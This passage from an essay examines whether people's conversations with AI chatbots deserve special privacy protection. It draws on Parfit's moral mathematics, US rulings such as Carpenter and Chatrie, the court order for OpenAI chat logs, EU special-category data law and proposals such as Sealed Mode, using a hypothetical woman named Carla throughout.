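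The argument that one more record adds little harm works only if the harm is already certain and the company has a good reason to store the chats. In practice, the harm is usually possible rather than certain, and the company may store chats only because it is convenient or profitable.

A few years later Parfit withdrew his claim about sets of acts. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that the claim rested mainly on intuitions about cases like the two murderers, where several acts each guarantee the same harm. Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) explains those cases differently. Neither murderer made the man's death more certain, but if each intended to kill him and didn't know about the other, each had reason to believe his shot would do harm. We can blame them both on that basis without considering what they did together.

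This takes us back to the effects of single acts, which helps a defender less than it seems to. A company that stores Carla's chats doesn't know whether her husband will get her other records, or whether they would be enough to convince him. If there is a 10% chance that the chat log will be what convinces him, storing it has an expected cost to her of £300, a tenth of the £3,000. The possibility that other records might also have convinced him doesn't reduce that cost to zero.

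The defender's best reply is that strangers already know so much about us from our data trails that one more record makes no difference. This reply is about facts more than principles. It resembles a version of the desert case that Parfit adds in the 1988 draft, in which the water cart is already full. An extra pint would only make it overflow, so there is no reason to pour it in.

Other records already reveal most of what a chatbot log could about a person's age, gender and home address. Anyone who can buy location data can see where a person sleeps, and learns little more if she also tells a chatbot her address. Those records reveal much less about her fears, her reasons and the plans she hasn't yet acted on. The claim that one more record adds little harm may therefore hold for most of the facts in a chatbot log, but not for the few that matter most.

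### The average user and the person with one secret

Many people's chatbot logs may contain no damaging facts that are missing from their other records. Suppose, to use invented figures, that somebody steals the logs of 1,000 people whom companies already track. For 995 of them, the added harm is annoyance worth £2. The other five each have a secret that appears only in their log and would cost them £50,000 if it came out. The typical person loses £2, but the average loss is about £252 because five people bear over 99% of the total.

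In this example, the defender can truthfully say that the log adds almost nothing for 99.5% of users, and the critic can truthfully say that it adds a quarter of a million pounds of harm. The defender's figure is more useful for judging whether a randomly chosen user should worry. But we need the critic's figure to decide how well a company should protect its logs, because the company holds all 1,000 of them.

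Messages about the most obviously dangerous subjects seem to be rare. The people Zaman and Garimella studied hardly ever mentioned their sexual orientation, and only about 1,600 of their 1.24 million messages fell under criminal records. This helps the defender less than it might appear, because a blackmailer needs only one message. Other secrets would fall under ordinary topics, as Carla's £3,000 would fall under money.

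A chat log that contains a dangerous secret may add little harm, because older records may already reveal it. The Pillar needed only app and location data to end Monsignor Burrill's career at the bishops' conference. Publishing his chats later might have embarrassed him further, but most of the damage had already happened. If a priest lost his faith and told only a chatbot, almost all the harm would come from the log, because he would still go to the same church at the same times and buy the same things.

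Carla starts in roughly the second priest's position and gradually moves towards Burrill's. In February, her chats may be the only record of her plan to leave, so deleting them would remove nearly all the evidence. By late May, she has paid a deposit, booked a van and spent three evenings at the new flat. Her husband could then discover the plan from her bank statement or her phone's location record, so deleting the chats would protect her much less.

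## Should rules treat conversations as a separate category?

### The court that found a difference in kind

American judges have already decided that location records differ in kind from other data trails. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of information people hand to a company. Under this third-party doctrine, police needed no warrant to get a suspect's cheques from his bank or to have his phone company list the numbers he had dialled.

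The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of records showing which antennas Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. According to Justia's case summary, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), prosecutors used a court order that required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. The Court ruled five to four that they needed a warrant, which requires probable cause, a higher standard. It based the ruling on the records' "depth, breadth, and comprehensive reach" and on the "inescapable and automatic nature" of their collection, as quoted in the American Constitution Society's *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt*.

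These reasons apply unevenly to chats. Chats go deeper than location records, since Carla's phone never recorded why she was waiting until June. But they cover less of a person's life, because a phone logs its owner's location day and night, while a chatbot stores only what people choose to type. The reason about how data is collected applies least, because Carla chose to tell a chatbot that she was afraid, whereas she could hardly live without a phone.

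The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026 weakened that last objection. Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. Google had the answer only because users had turned on a feature called Location History, so the government argued that they had chosen to share their movements. The Court disagreed, six to three, holding that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do" and that even two hours of location data needs protection. It supported protecting Location History by comparing it to a "personal journal" and to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A log of Carla's chats resembles this kind of private writing much more closely than a log of her movements does.

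Another phrase in the opinion could weaken the case for protecting chats. The Court said users hadn't truly shared their locations in the sense of "wanting a third party to see or use" them. Carla did want the chatbot to use her message, even if she didn't want any employee to see it.

### The letter and the envelope

A much older American distinction, between the content of a message and the details of its delivery, favours protecting conversations. In 1878 the Supreme Court held that officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, but not to read the outside of it. Under later rulings, police need a warrant to listen to a phone call, but the constitution doesn't require one for the numbers dialled. In 2010 a federal appeals court extended the protection of content to stored emails in *United States v. Warshak*. By this test, a phone's location was more like the outside of the envelope,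 so *Carpenter* was a major departure.

But a letter loses most of this protection when it arrives. If Carla writes to a friend, the friend can give the letter to the police. A chatbot company carries her message, like the post office, and also answers it, like the friend. Two lawyers, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), compare the company to the post office in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, arguing that a prompt is content in exactly the sense that *Warshak* protected. The email provider in that case also had a contractual right to look at messages, and the court held that the customer could still expect privacy.

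California's consumer privacy law treats the contents of a person's mail, emails and text messages as sensitive, unless the business holding them was the intended recipient. A chatbot company could argue that it is the intended recipient of its users' messages, and that this provision therefore doesn't cover them.

The table shows where American constitutional law stands on each of the four records when police want them from a company.

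| Record | Main rulings | Do police need a warrant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | *Carpenter* (2018), *Chatrie* (2026) | Normally, yes |
| Purchases, from a bank | *United States v. Miller* (1976) | No |
| Searches | State courts disagree | Depends on the state |
| Conversations | No binding ruling found | Probably, by analogy with email |

Colorado's highest court recognised a privacy interest in internet searches under the state constitution in 2023, Suarez and Mieczkowski report. Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no such interest in ordinary Google searches, according to the lawyer William Fallon. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal ruling on chats as of May, and Suarez and Mieczkowski still called the law on chats unsettled in July, after *Chatrie*. *Chatrie* casts serious doubt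 on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information at all, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

These rulings limit what police can demand, but agencies can sometimes buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available location data. Since brokers sell far more location data than chats, the constitution may in practice protect chats better than location data, even though the Supreme Court has ruled only on the latter.

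### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

The largest known court-ordered transfer of chats to outsiders arose from a copyright lawsuit, not from anything the users had done. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The court later narrowed the order, but the publishers could still request the logs OpenAI had already saved.

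The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant chats instead.

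Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein answered that ChatGPT users had weaker privacy interests because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*. He relied on three safeguards: the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the chats. Removing identifying details protects users less than it sounds, since Llama 3.3 guessed most donors' gender and country even from filtered chats.

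Stein's point about voluntary disclosure looks weaker since *Chatrie*, which rejected a similar argument five months later. But *Chatrie* doesn't overrule him, because it limits the government and this dispute is between private companies.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of obstruction over datasets and logs. In an October filing by OpenAI, its expert reported finding 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in a low number, and the publishers also wanted the logs to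 show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with their articles. Still, the court exposed millions of private conversations to lawyers and experts for a question that very few of them bear on directly. As of November, Stein had not yet decided whether the training was lawful, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

### Warrants and a question about Sherlock Holmes

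Prosecutors want particular people's chats as evidence of intention. Racovsky (2026) reports in *ChatGPT como testigo* that *The Washington Post* found at least 12 court cases in two years that used chatbot conversations, which experts said reveal thought and intention with unusual clarity. In many of these cases, investigators got the chats from the user's device, not from the AI company.

In September 2025, federal investigators went to OpenAI to identify a suspect in a child exploitation case whom they knew only by his online username. He had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that question. A single prompt could thus single out a person, as four location points could in the phone records study.

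The risk to innocent people grows when the question is common. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to leave a husband without being found might cover thousands of women, including Carla. American courts have disagreed about whether similar requests for location records are too broad, and the court in *Chatrie* sent that issue back to a lower court.

Investigators can also get a warrant fairly easily when they know who the suspect is. In June 2026, a judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a defendant in a securities fraud case. Kim had argued that the records would reveal his defence strategy. The judge left him free to claim privilege over specific items later.

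### Why Heppner's chats weren't privileged

Privilege gives stronger protection than a warrant requirement. Police with a warrant can read a diary and use it in court, but they normally can't use what someone told a lawyer in confidence while seeking legal advice.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that prosecutors could read a defendant's chats with Claude. Bradley Heppner, who was facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare material about his case after receiving a subpoena. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) gives two main reasons for the ruling: the chats weren't confidential, and Heppner hadn't made them at his lawyers' direction.

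Neither reason is specific to AI. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Judge Rakoff applied ordinary rules and didn't hold that using AI always forfeits privilege. Chats written at a lawyer's request, or with a business service that promises confidentiality, might have a stronger claim to privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* discusses the case alongside *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another court protected material that a litigant had prepared with AI. If Carla asked a consumer chatbot about her rights before the divorce, her husband's lawyers might be able to see the answer.

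### Europe's list

European data protection law defines its separate categories of data by subject. They cover data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify people. The law bans processing this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

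The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that information can count as special category data even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests, which could name a spouse or partner, were published online. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of special category data, because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

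In Case C-252/21, decided in 2023, the Court applied similar reasoning to Meta, which was linking people's visits to other websites and apps to their Facebook accounts. A visit to a gay dating site or a political party's page could reveal something on the list. The Court held that the ban applied even if the conclusion was wrong or Meta wasn't trying to draw it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

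That last rule could be very hard for chatbot companies to follow. Zaman and Hoque found health information in about a fifth of conversations, so almost any long history will contain some, and a company can't know what the next message will say. On a strict reading, the company would need explicit consent or another exception for nearly every user's log. Search companies would face the same problem, since a long search history would usually contain a sensitive item too.

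The list also leaves out most of what could hurt Carla, including her plan to leave, her fear of her husband and her £3,000. If she mentions that her sister is ill, though, the list covers that as health data.

A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited most of the special categories to data that directly reveals the sensitive fact. This would have excluded many searches and location records but kept statements such as "I'm depressed", so it would have come close to giving conversations separate status without mentioning them. The Commission left the change out of the proposal it published.

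### Ohm's lists and Solove's objection

The American legal scholar Paul Ohm defended lists of this kind in *Sensitive Information* (2015). He surveyed dozens of privacy laws and found four things that lead lawmakers to call information sensitive: it can cause harm, the harm is reasonably likely, people usually share it in confidence, and most people worry about it. He recommended borrowing "threat modelling" from computer security, which means asking who might attack whom, and with what information. On that basis, he wanted to add precise location and some data about communications to the lists.

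Daniel Solove, in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), argues that legal lists of sensitive data can't work. If a program can infer religion from searches and pregnancy from shopping, then almost all personal data is sensitive, and a category that includes almost everything is useless. He also thinks sensitivity is the wrong test, since ordinary data such as an address can get someone killed. He thinks the law should depend on how people use data and on the harm or risk that results.

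The papers agree more than their titles suggest, because Ohm also considers information sensitive because of the harm it can cause. They differ on whether lawmakers can usefully list likely harms in advance.

The evidence on inference supports Solove most strongly for facts that privacy laws already list. Facebook Likes revealed ethnicity and sexual orientation fairly well, and YouTube searches revealed religion better than chats did. The evidence supports him less for health, since the Bing program's cancer alarms were mostly wrong except at the strictest setting. It supports him least for plans, fears and reasons, which other records rarely reveal and no major privacy law lists. A category for stated intentions would therefore be harder to get around by inferring the same information from other records than the existing category for religion is.

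But such a category would be very hard to apply. A company would have to read every message to find the ones that contained a plan or a fear, which would itself intrude on people's privacy. Protecting all conversations would be simpler, but recipes would then get as much protection as escape plans. Ohm could defend this by pointing out that a company has to secure its database before it knows who will attack it. Rules about how data may be used would not have helped the patients whose records were stolen from Vastaamo, because the thief was already breaking the law.

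Solove can reply that his approach covers risk as well as harm, so a regulator could require strong security for chats because a leak would be so damaging. That seems right, and it means the two approaches lead to similar rules for storing data. Solove's approach is better for regulating how data is used, because a ban on pitching expensive loans to people in distress would protect Carla whether the lender learned of her distress from a chat, a search or a data broker.

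### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose regulating the conclusions companies draw from data, instead of the data itself. Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate. The person could then challenge the inference.

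Requiring companies to defend their guesses about people would work well for searches and location records. If a lender marked a customer as likely to separate because her phone had been near a law firm, it would have to defend a guess that is wrong for most people whose phones are recorded there. The requirement would also help with chatbot memory, which can record a few bad nights as "has insomnia".

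It would give her much less protection for what she told the chatbot directly. If she types that she is leaving in June, the company hardly needs to infer anything, and a challenge to its accuracy would fail because the statement is true. The requirement to show relevance might still help her, since a lender would have to explain why her marriage should affect her interest rate. The European rulings on inferred facts came later and provide some of the same protection, but they apply only to subjects on the list and don't require the inference to be accurate.

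### AI privilege

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that conversations with AI need something like the privilege people have with lawyers and doctors. This would make conversations a fully separate category, since words typed to a chatbot would be protected but the same words typed into a search box would not.

The usual argument for privilege is that people wouldn't speak frankly without it, but they already do so with chatbots. In a survey for DuckDuckGo, which sells itself on privacy, one in three AI users said they had told a chatbot secrets that they kept from people they trust. Three quarters didn't know, or weren't sure, that law enforcement can subpoena chats, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). A privilege might therefore not make people more open now, but it could stop them from becoming guarded as they learn that chats can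 be subpoenaed. Neil Richards's argument for intellectual privacy would support it on those grounds.

Ohm's test also gives some support to a privilege for chats, because people confide in chatbots. But a privilege covering every chat would hide evidence of crimes and of harm done by the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025 after finding his ChatGPT conversations. If the privilege belonged to the user, his family could probably waive it, but a company able to claim it might use it to protect itself.

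Solove's approach suggests a narrower rule. The law could protect people who use a chatbot for a purpose covered by an existing privilege, such as preparing a legal defence or seeking therapy, with the same exceptions for danger and crime. Even this would be hard to justify given how companies treat chats now. Christakis argues that nobody can credibly ask courts to stay out of conversations that the provider can reuse, review and make money from.

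### Sealed Mode

Christakis would therefore start with the companies. He proposes Sealed Mode, a separate setting for conversations about topics such as health and mental wellbeing. Companies would not use these conversations for advertising, or to train models except for narrow safety purposes. Any memory would stay within Sealed Mode, where the user could see and delete it. Companies would delete chats quickly by default, minimize routine human access, and log each time someone viewed a chat.

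This combines both sides of the dispute by singling out health, as a list in Ohm's sense would, and by banning training and advertising, the kind of limit on use that Solove favours. But because it covers only a listed topic, it would miss Carla's question about rent, as would Meta's list of topics excluded from advertising. Letting users seal any conversation would solve this without anyone having to define a sensitive topic.

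A law Utah passed in 2025 similarly applies to one type of product, mental health chatbots. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or share them with outsiders, with some exceptions, and may not use them to target adverts. The law probably doesn't protect people who confide in a general assistant instead, as most do.

A court can also override rules about deletion, as one did in May 2025. Technical limits are harder to override. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer the kind of warrant at issue in *Chatrie*. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see or keep them. A chatbot company that used such a system throughout would have no readable chats to sell, leak or hand over. It also couldn't go back and check whether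 a user had been planning a shooting, and some of the most urgent messages would be in a lane for mental health.

None of this would keep out Carla's husband if he had her unlocked phone, unless the sealed lane had its own passcode. European data protection law exempts purely personal and household activity, so it may not apply to him, but other laws might.
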